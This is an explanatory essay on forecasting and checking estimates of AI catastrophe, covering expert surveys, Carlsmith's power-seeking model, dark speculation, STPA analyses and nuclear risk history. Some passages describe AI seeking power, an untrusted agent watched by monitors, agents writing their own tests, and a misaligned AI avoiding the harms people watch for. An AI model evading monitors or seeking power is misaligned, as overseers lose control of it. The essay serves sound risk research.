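Forecasts about AI can go out of date within months, so the Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. It includes AI scientists, economists, people from industry and policy, superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June. The panel estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10 per cent of humanity dies within five years. In the survey's slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

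| Median expert's estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Much therefore depends on how likely rapid progress is. Someone who ignores intermediate scenarios and gives rapid progress a 10 per cent chance would put the risk by 2100 at about 2.8 per cent. A 50 per cent chance would raise that to 6 per cent. The panel thought smaller disasters much more likely. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage.

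The panel's forecasts of AI progress may be too conservative. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI score on a set of very hard programming problems would be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed, and concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress. A reader commenting on the post advised caution because the model had solved only five problems out of 15.

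The pattern recurred in spring 2026. Experts predicted that by the end of the year the best model would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80 per cent success. While the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) also reports that experts now expect AI to have somewhat more influence on society by 2040 than they did nine months earlier. Their median date for artificial general intelligence, assuming it arrives before 2100, was 2050. The survey defined it as AI that outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at a reasonable cost.

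Other forecasters have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey of 421 people, mostly recruited online, half of whom expected machines to surpass human workers at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts for five AI benchmarks were mostly close. They predicted a score of 40 per cent on a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems, and the result was 40.7 per cent. They were less accurate about effects outside the laboratory. They predicted that three leading AI companies would have combined annual revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also gave only a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of biological and similar risks to High, which it did. Forecasters therefore do not always underestimate progress, but those who predict test scores well may not predict harm well.

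The wording of questions can also mislead. One of the panel's early questions asked what share of the panel would eventually say that progress had been slow, moderate or rapid, and the organisers first reported the answers as probabilities. But everyone could be certain that a quarter of the panel will choose "rapid" without believing that rapid progress has a one-in-four chance. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the panel, after readers pointed this out.

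### Carlsmith's six steps

Surveys usually ask for the chance of catastrophe directly. In his 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith instead divided the question into six steps and estimated the chance of each, assuming all the earlier ones had happened.

| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can affordably build highly capable AI systems that make and carry out plans | 65% | 65% |
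| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build safe ones than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some of them seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

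Carlsmith estimated the probability at about 5 per cent, and had raised it to more than 10 per cent by 2022. Reviewers of the report gave their own probabilities for the same steps, and their overall estimates ranged from less than one in a million to more than 75 per cent. Splitting the question into steps showed where they disagreed but did not lead them to agree.

Some critics think that multiplying the probabilities of many steps makes a catastrophe look too unlikely. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the "multiple-stage fallacy", and Nate Soares, who reviewed Carlsmith's estimate, made a similar objection to it. People hesitate to give any step a probability close to 100 per cent, so the product of a long chain is almost automatically small. When they estimate a later step, they may also not fully take into account that the earlier ones have happened.

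An invented example shows how much this second mistake can matter. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. If it is hard, each of six steps towards catastrophe has a 90 per cent chance, and if it is easy, each has a 30 per cent chance. The average for any one step is 60 per cent, and multiplying six of these averages together gives 4.7 per cent. The correct answer is the average of the probabilities of catastrophe in the two cases, 53.1 and 0.07 per cent, which is about 27 per cent. A careful forecaster would reach this answer by treating every step that happens as evidence that AI is hard to control, and so raising the conditional probabilities from 60 per cent to 75, then 84, and eventually almost 90.

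So the multiplication is sound when the forecaster conditions each step correctly, as Carlsmith set out to do. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman also found a bias in the other direction, in which people often judge a detailed story more likely than one of its own parts. Splitting the story into steps guards against this. The choice of steps still matters a good deal. Someone could list six things that must all go right for humanity to stay safe, give each an 80 per cent chance, and arrive at a 74 per cent chance of disaster. Forecasters can test themselves by estimating the chance of disaster from a list of steps to disaster and the chance of safety from a list of steps to safety. If the two chances do not add up to 100 per cent, the framing has influenced the answer.

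### Is disagreement noise?

One way to treat experts' differences is as random error around a truth that averaging will approach. How well this works depends on whether their errors are independent. If each expert's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two experts have correlation ρ, then the average of n experts has variance

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Averaging the estimates of 100 experts cuts the variance to a hundredth of a single expert's if their errors are uncorrelated, but if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, no number of experts can cut it below half. Both effects appeared in the tournament, where pooling improved forecasts overall but could not correct the low expectations of AI progress that most participants shared.

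The other reading is that persistent disagreement shows that no single probability distribution is justified. A smaller study from 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, supports this reading to some extent. It brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics to find out why they disagreed. The median worried participant gave a 20 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.12 per cent. Averaging these figures gives about 10 per cent, and taking the geometric mean of their odds gives 1.7 per cent, but neither result represents the view of either camp. The two groups were closer when they considered a wider range of very bad outcomes over the next 1,000 years, with medians of about 40 and 30 per cent. Their dispute was therefore partly about how quickly the world can change,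 which is a disagreement about causes rather than a random error in reading the same evidence.

One side may be wrong, so disagreement alone does not prove that every estimate is unjustified. Karger and colleagues' explanation, that people look for confirmation, implies that some of the gap comes from bias. The wet-lab trial suggests that forecasters' estimates can move closer together when they receive a clear result. Pooling estimates is a reasonable way to remove noise for questions like that one, where an answer will arrive soon and people share a picture of how things work. Neither condition holds for extinction by 2100, and a pooled figure mostly reflects who was invited and which pooling rule the analyst chose. Analysts can still report each camp's estimate with its reasons and leave decision-makers to work with the range.

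### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems can now do much of this forecasting. In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters at predicting real future events. The comparison relies on human forecasts from 2024, so it becomes less reliable over time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that on 5 September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting competition, for the first time, and that other AIs came second and fifth.

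The newest result is slightly less favourable to AI. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a difference easily explained by chance, whereas a year earlier they had led by about 20. Four of the professionals beat every individual bot. A larger team of all 274 bots did worse than the team of ten, trailing the professionals by about 12 points.

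It is less clear that AI can supply the numbers a causal risk model needs. Those numbers are mostly conditional probabilities, such as the chance that an attack succeeds if the attacker has a certain model. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts there expect gradual improvement but think the systems still trail the best humans. Developers also improve their bots by rerunning them on past events, but there are no past AI catastrophes to use.

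Simulated experts are also likely to share mistakes when one language model plays them all, as in Murray and colleagues' study of cyberattacks, which simulated five. If the five experts' errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging their estimates reduces the variance by only 16 per cent, and their close agreement may look like confidence.

The advantage of AI forecasters is speed. Hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, and the virology forecasts were out of date within months. An AI panel could revise hundreds of estimates on the day a new model appeared, and human experts could concentrate on the few that changed most. Before relying on those revisions, analysts would need to know how well the systems answer conditional questions. The Forecasting Research Institute is preparing to measure this.

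## How can analysts find harms that nobody has thought of?

Expert panels can forecast only the events that someone asks them about. Carpenter and colleagues address the earlier step of identifying those events. They sort possible catastrophes into three groups: those that people have observed, those that people have imagined but not observed, and those that nobody has imagined. A catastrophe leaves the last group when somebody first describes it or when it happens. History would eventually reveal every possible catastrophe, but society would have to suffer each one. They propose instead a method called dark speculation, which involves deliberately describing catastrophes and then asking insurance specialists how likely and how costly each would be.

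### Why past losses mislead

The Roman poet Lucretius wrote that a river seems enormous to someone who has never seen a larger one. The writer Nassim Nicholas Taleb uses the term "Lucretius problem" for the tendency to assume that nothing can be worse than the worst event on record.

Short records are likely to miss rare catastrophes. If a catastrophe happens on average once a century, there is a 61 per cent chance that 50 years of records contain no case of it. For a record covering only the four years or so since ChatGPT's release, the chance is 96 per cent. Even a long record might be a poor guide, because the worst possible loss may grow as AI systems become more capable and more companies depend on them.

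### How dark speculation works

The process needs two separate groups. An agency, which could be a government body, an insurer or a non-profit, writes the stories. Underwriters, who decide what insurers should charge for taking on a risk, then judge them.

Suppose the agency writes about an AI system that orders medicines for hundreds of hospitals. The story names the people, machines and organisations involved and puts the events in order. The system misreads a supplier's notice, every hospital orders the same drug on the same morning, and the wholesaler runs out by noon. The underwriters read the story and estimate how likely such an event is over a given period and how much it would cost. They also revise their estimates for catastrophes that have happened. The agency combines the estimates for imagined and observed events, publishes the result with the story, and begins another story.

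Carpenter and colleagues want each narrative to contain at least one turning point, where a different action by a person or machine would have prevented the disaster. In the hospital story, the wholesaler might notice hundreds of identical orders but have no authority to hold them. Giving it that authority is a possible safeguard that analysts might not have considered without the story.

The two groups are separate because people who write about disasters may come to believe in them. Carpenter and colleagues worry about a "red line event", an imagined catastrophe with an expected loss so large that a regulator would delay or ban a technology. A single overwrought story can have this effect early on, when there are few others to average it with. If four stories about one kind of risk each have an expected loss of $20 million a year, adding a fifth with $1 billion raises the average to $216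 million. If there were already 99 stories at $20 million, adding the $1 billion story would raise the average only to about $30 million.

Sceptical underwriters can correct an exaggerated story by giving it a very low probability. In the mathematical model, this works if they lower the probability more sharply for more extreme stories. Carpenter and colleagues assume that underwriters might behave this way but have not tested it. If the underwriters are as anxious as the writers, the process produces more false alarms than an analyst who never speculated.

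Publishing the stories also involves a trade-off. A good story is useful to every company and government, so each has a reason to wait for someone else to pay for it. Publication lets them all benefit, but criminals can read the story too, and a misaligned AI system (one that pursues aims its developers did not intend) might learn which harms people are watching for and choose another. Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some of the speculation private, although this would make it harder for organisations to learn from one another.

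### The terrorism insurance precedent

American insurers already estimate their losses from imagined terrorist attacks. After the attacks of September 2001, many insurers stopped covering terrorism, and in 2002 Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, under which the government shares the largest losses. As part of this programme, the US Treasury gives insurers the place, time and extent of damage of a hypothetical attack, and they estimate what they would pay for damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers.

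Insurers can answer these requests, known as data calls, because they know which buildings and employers they cover in the affected area. However, data calls mainly cover the size of the loss. Dark speculation also requires its probability, which insurers can't get from their policy records. Data calls are also a less helpful precedent for a disaster that spreads. After an attack in one district, an insurer can add up its policies there, but a fault in a widely used AI model could affect customers in every country at once.

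### The loss model

Carpenter and colleagues borrow a standard model from insurance, the compound Poisson process, in which losses of random size arrive at random times. The total loss by time t is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

where N(t) is the number of catastrophes so far and each Z is the cost of one of them. If catastrophes arrive at an average rate of λ a year and cost ξ on average, the expected loss is λ × ξ a year. For observed events, an analyst estimates λ by dividing the number of events by the number of years, and ξ by averaging their costs. For imagined events, both numbers come from the underwriters. Carpenter and colleagues add the observed and imagined parts together and call the result the process-knowable risk estimate, because it leaves out whatever nobody has yet imagined.

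Suppose AI accidents happen twice a year and cost $5 million each, so the expected loss from observed events is $10 million a year. The agency then describes a catastrophe that would cost $10 billion, and the underwriters give it a 1 in 100 chance each year. This catastrophe adds $100 million a year to the expected loss, ten times the amount from observed events.

In the model, an analyst who does no organised speculation may still think of the catastrophe, with probability π. This analyst's estimate is too low by (1 − π) × λ × ξ on average. Every line of the table except the last is based on the assumption that the underwriters are right, and the last line shows the result if they are wrong.

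| Analyst | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|
| Counts observed events only | $10 million |
| Has a 25 per cent chance of thinking of the catastrophe | $35 million on average |
| Uses the underwriters' estimate | $110 million |
| Uses an estimate that makes the catastrophe ten times too likely | $1,010 million |

Analysts who count only observed events also underestimate how much losses can vary. Assuming that every event of a given kind causes the same loss, the standard deviation of annual losses is about $7 million for the ordinary accidents alone and about $1 billion with the catastrophe included. The catastrophe would bankrupt an insurer that had based its reserves on the smaller figure.

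These results support speculation less than they seem to, because the model measures the unspeculative analyst's error against the speculator's estimate, not the truth. Carpenter and colleagues allow for random mistakes by the underwriters, but assume that these are as likely to be too high as too low. They also say that even biased speculation is better than none if it produces new scenarios, but the last line of the table suggests a stricter condition. If the true figure is $110 million, the analyst who ignores the catastrophe is $100 million too low, while the one who uses the inflated probability is $900 million too high. In this example, including the imagined event reduces the error only if the underwriters overestimate its contribution by less than a factor of two.

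The model also leaves out some kinds of harm. Its full version has a term for losses that build up steadily, but the speculation process excludes that term by design and covers only sudden jumps. It would therefore miss a gradual decline in doctors' skills as they come to rely on AI. Catastrophes in the model also occur independently of one another, although Carpenter and colleagues accept that real attacks may cluster after someone discovers a new weakness, and that damage to one sector can spread to others.

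### Searching for unsafe interactions

A team of writers may fail to think of some harms. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from safety engineering, gives analysts a fixed series of questions so that they depend less on inspiration. It uses no probabilities and is based on the premise that accidents in complex systems often come from inadequate control. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) notes that a loss can occur even when every component in a control loop is working properly.

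Analysts can look for harms that occur even when the safeguards work as intended. Suppose the bank's AI payment system makes 20 payments a minute, a monitor reports suspicious activity every 30 minutes, and a fraud officer freezes the system as soon as a report arrives. Up to 600 payments could go out before the officer learns of the first bad one. An analyst drawing a fault tree would look for parts that fail and might miss this delay.

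STPA has four stages. Analysts begin by naming the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the whole system that would cause a loss if other conditions were bad enough. Analysts next draw a diagram showing who or what controls each process and what information each controller receives. They then check each control action in the diagram for four ways it could be unsafe, as in this example of the officer freezing the payment system.

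| How the action could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes it | The officer does not freeze the system during a fraud |
| Taking it causes harm | The officer freezes the system on payday because of a false alarm, and wages go unpaid |
| It comes at the wrong time | The officer freezes the system after the money has left |
| It lasts for the wrong time | The officer restarts the system before anyone has fixed the weakness |

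In the last stage, analysts ask why each unsafe action might happen. The officer might act late because the reports go to a colleague who is on holiday, or because a manager must approve any freeze.

### What STPA has found in AI companies

In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied STPA to an imaginary AI company. An AI agent of unknown trustworthiness helps with research, while other models and a human auditor check its work for attempts to leak confidential code. Mylius started from an existing sketch of a safety case for this arrangement, listed 18 hazards, and traced some of the ways they could arise.

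Several of the causes were human or organisational. Staff might detect a leak but delay shutting the agent down because an important project is nearly finished, and the security team might lack the authority to overrule them. The auditor might trust the agent because its explanations are persuasive. Another cause was an ordinary software fault that stops a safety measure from working, combined with a failure to check whether it worked. Evaluating the model alone would be unlikely to reveal any of these problems.

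Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that unstructured methods may miss, though other systematic methods might find them too. The safety case sketch was not meant to be exhaustive, so comparing STPA's results with it does not show how many of the same causes a good brainstorming session would have found. Some evidence of STPA's practical value comes from outside AI safety. In a Google pilot that Mylius describes, two engineers working part-time for five months used STPA to study the reliability of a service. They found defects, and correcting these earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

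In a later application, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) combines STPA with two related methods to examine whether developers' published policies make sense as control systems. It studies a typical developer, modelled from public documents, that uses an AI agent to write its own software. Those documents identify someone who can widen an AI system's deployment, but nobody who can narrow or pause it. Developers may have assigned these duties privately, but outsiders cannot check.

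Carlucci and colleagues also looked for ways that ordinary use could weaken good controls. A company might grant more exceptions to its access rules, remove alarms that rarely detect anything and give each reviewer more code to check. Each change may be sensible, but they all respond to the same pressure to work faster, so together they weaken several safeguards at once. If the AI agent writes more and more of the tests used to check the software, its mistakes may also become part of the standard by which reviewers judge its later work.

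Carlucci and colleagues give no likelihoods and do not rank their findings, because numbers based on public documents would look more reliable than they are. They have not confirmed that any of these problems occurs in a real company. They also expect other analysts to draw different diagrams and find different hazards. STPA gives analysts a systematic set of questions, but they still decide what to include.

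The most important of those decisions is which losses analysts name at the start. STPA is good at finding unforeseen ways that an already named loss, such as stolen code or a halted payment system, could happen, but it helps much less with finding kinds of loss that nobody has considered.

Analysts can widen the starting list by varying the properties of known risks. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes risks along seven dimensions, including whether anyone intends the harm, whether the AI succeeds at something dangerous or fails at something useful, whether one AI agent or several are involved, and whether the harm is a direct effect or a consequence of an earlier one. Taking two values for six of the dimensions and three for the other gives 192 combinations. Chin uses the scheme to describe six familiar catastrophic risks,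 but an analyst could also ask what harm might fit each combination that matches no familiar risk. Many combinations would yield nothing, and the method would still miss a harm that differs from known risks in a way the seven dimensions don't cover.

### Scenarios and simulation games

Scenario planners start by imagining whole futures instead of single accidents. They choose the uncertainties that matter most, such as how fast AI improves and who controls it, and combine them into a few consistent descriptions of the world. Policymakers then ask what could go wrong in each. In 2023 the British government's science office published five scenarios for AI in 2030, including one in which AI falls short of expectations.

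The OECD has also written scenarios for 2030, which range from a plateau in AI progress to an acceleration. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) reports that the OECD gives the scenarios no probabilities and thinks current evidence cannot rule any of them out. The OECD's analysts studied trends, searched for early signs of change, and mapped the forces and technologies that could drive progress. Xavier recommends that public bodies adopt rules they could still use whether progress slows, continues or accelerates.

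Scenarios of this kind can help analysts notice harms that a list of accidents would miss. A hospital planner who imagines a world where AI progress has stopped might realise that suppliers could go bankrupt and leave hospitals with systems that nobody maintains. But if a scenario describes only the general state of the world, the planner still has to find the harm, and four or five scenarios cover only a small part of what could happen. Scenarios therefore work better as a setting for more detailed analysis than as a substitute for it.

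Simulation games add opponents, who can do things an analyst would never have thought of. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that nobody, however imaginative, can list the things that would never occur to them. In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the development of advanced AI, players lead governments and technology companies and decide what to build, whom to cooperate with and how much to spend on safety. In 2025, drawing on 43 games held over four years, its facilitators reported that races between players were destabilising and that international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe.

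Those conclusions depend partly on the rules, since the designers decide how dangerous a race is. If a race led to disaster in half the games, that would not mean the real probability of disaster was one half. A surprising move is still useful because it shows that a sequence of decisions nobody had written down makes sense to the people making them. Carpenter and colleagues suggest using games with competing players to generate new narratives for the underwriters to assess.

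### Vivid stories and their probabilities

Professionals also show the bias towards detailed stories that Tversky and Kahneman found. In 1982, one group of forecasters estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. Another group gave a higher probability to a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break.

Underwriters reading a catastrophe narrative could easily make the same mistake. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance each year that AI will cause a national shortage of some medicine. The agency's story adds five details, such as the drug, the season and the wholesaler. If the shortage happens, each detail has an even chance of being right, given that the earlier ones are. The exact story then has a 1 in 3,200 chance of happening in any year.

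It is unclear which probability the underwriters should give each story. If the agency writes ten stories about medicine shortages and the underwriters give each one the probability of the whole class, the total is ten times too high. If they give each story only the probability of its exact events, the total is 1 in 320, about three times too low. Carpenter and colleagues avoid double counting in their model by averaging the stories within a category and adding up only categories that do not overlap. But somebody has to draw the boundaries, and categories can overlap because one faulty AI model could cause a medicine shortage and a banking failure on the same day.

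Underwriters need details such as how many hospitals are affected and for how long to estimate the loss, so agencies can't solve the problem by writing vaguer stories. In the model, richer narratives make the loss estimates more precise but also cost more to produce. A sensible compromise would be to estimate the loss from the detailed story and ask separately how often anything of that general kind might happen.

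### When to stop looking

Speculation could go on forever. Carpenter and colleagues propose continuing as long as the benefits of another round outweigh the effort of writing and assessing another story. The benefits include a better risk estimate and ideas for new safeguards. They expect speculation to help most in the early rounds, and analysts may learn less from later stories about the same kind of disaster. But new technology can create new kinds of disaster, so it may never be right to stop for good.

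The rule is hard to apply because the agency must value a story that nobody has written yet. Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many fish they have not caught, and their method can give a rough estimate of how many harms are missing. Suppose two teams work separately, and one lists 40 possible harms and the other 30, with 20 on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's harms. If it found half of all harms, there are about 60 altogether. The teams have found 50 different ones between them, so about ten are missing.

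This estimate assumes that the teams think independently. If they have read the same books, they might have 27 harms in common instead of 20. The same calculation would then suggest that only one or two were missing, even though both teams had overlooked more. Using the same language model would also make their lists more alike, and a model that has learned from existing text may tend to suggest disasters people have already written about. Carlucci and colleagues used language models to suggest hazards and warn that this can skew which ones analysts consider. Carpenter and colleagues recommend diverse teams and outside checks on how they generate scenarios, but accept that analysts will still miss some harms.

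### Underwriters without data

Underwriters do not have the missing evidence. A review cited by Carpenter and colleagues found that modellers in cyber insurance, the nearest existing market, rely on claims data to correct their errors, and that few studies measure how severe the losses are. There are no claims from an AI catastrophe to use in this way. The history of terrorism insurance is also discouraging. The American programme exists because many insurers would not cover the risk alone.

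Underwriters are used to turning a description of damage into a sum of money and to asking what a story leaves out. They also normally have a reason to be careful, because they lose money if they price a risk too low. But in dark speculation nobody has to sell insurance at the estimated price, so underwriters lose that incentive unless the agency rewards accuracy in some other way. Without such a reward, their estimates of likelihood may be no better than those of other experts.

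Even so, a likelihood estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten may be good enough for choosing a safeguard. Suppose the medicine shortage would cost $2 billion, and that letting the wholesaler hold suspicious orders would cost $1 million a year and reduce the loss to $500 million. If the underwriters give the shortage a 1 in 50 chance each year, the safeguard prevents an expected loss of $30 million a year. If the true chance is 1 in 500, it prevents an expected loss of $3 million a year and is still worth buying. The safeguard costs more than it saves only if the chance is below 1 in 1,500.

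## How can anyone check an estimate of something that has never happened?

If underwriters give a national medicine shortage a 1 in 50 chance each year and ten years pass without one, they have learned very little about whether they were right. Ten years without a shortage has an 82 per cent chance if the true figure is 1 in 50 and a 98 per cent chance if it is 1 in 500. Estimates for rarer events take even longer to check. Nuclear power, space flight and banking have existed long enough for people to compare some of the risk estimates in those fields with what happened.

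### The Reactor Safety Study and its reviewers

In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission polled experts and put the risk of a severe reactor accident at around one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year), according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. The Commission admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure. In 1966 General Electric reached the same number by multiplication, reasoning that each of three major subsystems would fail once in 100 years, so all three would fail together once in a million years.

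Sixty people spent three years and about $4 million on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which traced thousands of possible accidents. They estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years, and gave the uncertainty in their accident probabilities as a factor of five either way.

At the time, American commercial reactors of the same type had run for about 200 reactor-years without a melt. That record was consistent with the estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year but could not confirm it, because it ruled out only rates above about 1 in 67 with 95 per cent confidence. Ruling out rates above 1 in 20,000 with the same confidence would take 60,000 reactor-years without a melt, or 600 years for 100 reactors.

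Reviewers could still check the reasoning. After a member of Congress complained about the study, the regulator appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. In their *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) judged the fault trees and event trees sound, but they were certain that the study's analysts had understated the margin of error and could not say by how much.

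The group also could not tell whether the estimate was too high or too low. The analysts had made the risk look larger by not allowing for operators who improvise their way out of trouble, and smaller by dealing inadequately with common-cause failures. The group was also unconvinced that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could use the method to show with high confidence that the risk was well below the limit set by experience.

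Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* compared the Lewis committee's findings with a critique by EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute. The two reviews agreed on most points, including that the study's margin of error was too narrow. Science Applications thought it was too small by a factor of 13. It also thought the study's average was probably 12 times too high, though Lewis and colleagues had considered it impossible to determine whether the average was too high.

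In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1979) withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary and declared the overall risk figure unreliable, but let its staff keep using the method to compare designs and possible accidents. Ten weeks later, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, after the reactor lost its feedwater and a relief valve stuck open. The study's analysts had ranked operating upsets, small coolant leaks and human error among the important contributors to risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the regulator's priorities did not reflect this. The accident suggested that the analysts had identified important sources of risk, though one meltdown could not show whether their estimate of 1 in 20,000 was right.

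### Predicted and observed meltdowns

By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had run for 15,247 reactor-years. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, counts eight reactors in which a significant amount of fuel melted, three of them at Fukushima. That is about one per 1,900 reactor-years. The table shows how surprising this record would be if the true rate were lower.

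| True rate per reactor-year | Meltdowns expected | Chance of eight or more | Chance of six or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 (the 1975 estimate) | 0.76 | 1 in 700,000 | 1 in 7,000 |
| 1 in 4,000 (top of the 1975 range) | 3.8 | 4% | 19% |
| 1 in 1,900 (the observed rate) | 8 | 55% | 81% |

The last column treats Fukushima as one accident. Raju considers this wrong for calculating a rate, since all three reactors contribute to the total years of operation. But a single tsunami caused all three meltdowns, so they are weaker evidence against an estimate than three independent accidents would be. The test is also imperfect because the 1975 study covered only American water-cooled reactors, while Raju's list includes Chernobyl and two French reactors of other designs. Even so, the record fits the top of the stated range much better than the middle.

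Raju mainly disputes newer estimates. Areva put core damage in its EPR reactor at about 1 in 1.4 million reactor-years, and Westinghouse put it at about 1 in 2 million for its AP1000. He concludes that the historical record rules out such figures with very high confidence, even if safety standards have improved exponentially. The evidence doesn't support a conclusion that strong, because the damaged reactors were older designs and a new one might be much safer. But the record gives no reason to trust a figure that small just because a fault tree produced it. The tsunami at Fukushima disabled 12 of the plant's 13 backup diesel generators at once. If each generator had an independent one-in-ten chance of failing in a given year, 12 would fail in the same year about once in 85 billion years.

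Even the observed rate of nuclear accidents depends on what one counts. The World Nuclear Association's *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors* lists three significant accidents in over 20,000 reactor-years, or fewer than one per 6,700. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* lists ten cases of core damage in just over 19,000 reactor-years, counting Fukushima as one, although it considers the present risk significantly lower than that rate. Anyone testing an AI risk estimate against events would do well to define beforehand which events count.

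### The shuttle and the banks

NASA's managers put the chance of losing a space shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while engineers who worked on it gave figures nearer 1 in 100. The physicist Richard Feynman publicised the gap after helping to investigate the loss of Challenger in 1986.

Challenger broke up on the programme's 25th flight. The 24 safe flights had done little to settle the disagreement, because a run like that had a 79 per cent chance even if the engineers were right. But a first loss on the 25th flight was nearly 800 times as likely on the engineers' figure as on the managers'. Someone who had been 99 per cent sure that the managers were right, and who thought the engineers' figure was the only alternative, should then have put the chance that the managers were right at about 11 per cent. NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights by the time it retired the fleet in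 2011.

One accident can therefore refute a very low estimate, but a long run of successes does little to support it. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares the engineers' position with that of people who warn about AI. Both groups lacked large statistical trials and had to rely on rough expert judgement because a decision had to be made. The engineers did have the advantage of being able to examine seals damaged on earlier flights.

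Banks can check some of their estimates much faster. Many use a measure called value at risk, often defined as the daily trading loss they should exceed on only one day in 100. If the model is correct, a bank should have two or three such days in 250 trading days, and the chance of ten or more is about 1 in 4,000. In the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, some large banks had far more than ten such days in a year. Their models relied heavily on data from calmer markets, and losses that had seemed unrelated happened at the same time.

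The daily check did show that the models were wrong, but only once the crisis had begun. A model fitted to calm years looks accurate until the calm ends. The check also covered only ordinary bad days. International rules required banks to hold capital against loan losses so large that they should occur once in 1,000 years, and no bank has the records to test such a figure. Touzet and colleagues credit risk modelling with reducing risks in finance and insurance, but one of the two works they cite for this dates from 2007, before the worst of the crisis.

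### When the analysis may be flawed

A low estimate may also be wrong because of a mistake in the analysis. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a report gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that its argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

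Suppose a developer puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a million. A reader thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the analysis contains a serious flaw, and that the risk would be one in a thousand if it did. The reader's overall probability of a catastrophe is then 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01, or about 11 in a million. About 10 of those 11 come from the possible flaw. If the developer refined its analysis and lowered the estimate to one in a billion, the reader's total would fall only to about 10 in a million.

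A 1 per cent chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model of the medical literature, which suggests that between 0.1 and 1 per cent of papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Retractions catch only errors that other researchers notice and consider serious. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in roughly 1 to 2 per cent of cases, although lives depend on it. In one sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 per cent of statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

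To estimate the chance of a flaw, Ord and colleagues separate an argument into a background theory, a model built on it and the calculations. An analyst might be 99.9 per cent sure of the theory, 95 per cent sure of the model if the theory holds, and 99 per cent sure of the arithmetic. Multiplied together, these give the whole argument about a 94 per cent chance of being sound. For an asteroid's path, the theory is Newton's or Einstein's. AI analysts have no comparably strong theory of what an AI system will do, so they should expect their confidence in the theory to be much lower than 99.9 per cent.

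Ord and colleagues accept that a flaw can also mean the true risk is smaller, but when an estimate is already close to zero, almost any replacement will be higher. The same reasoning lowers estimates close to 100 per cent and hardly affects those in the middle. It is therefore a reason to doubt claims that a system is almost perfectly safe, but it is little help in deciding whether the chance of an AI catastrophe is 2 per cent or 10.

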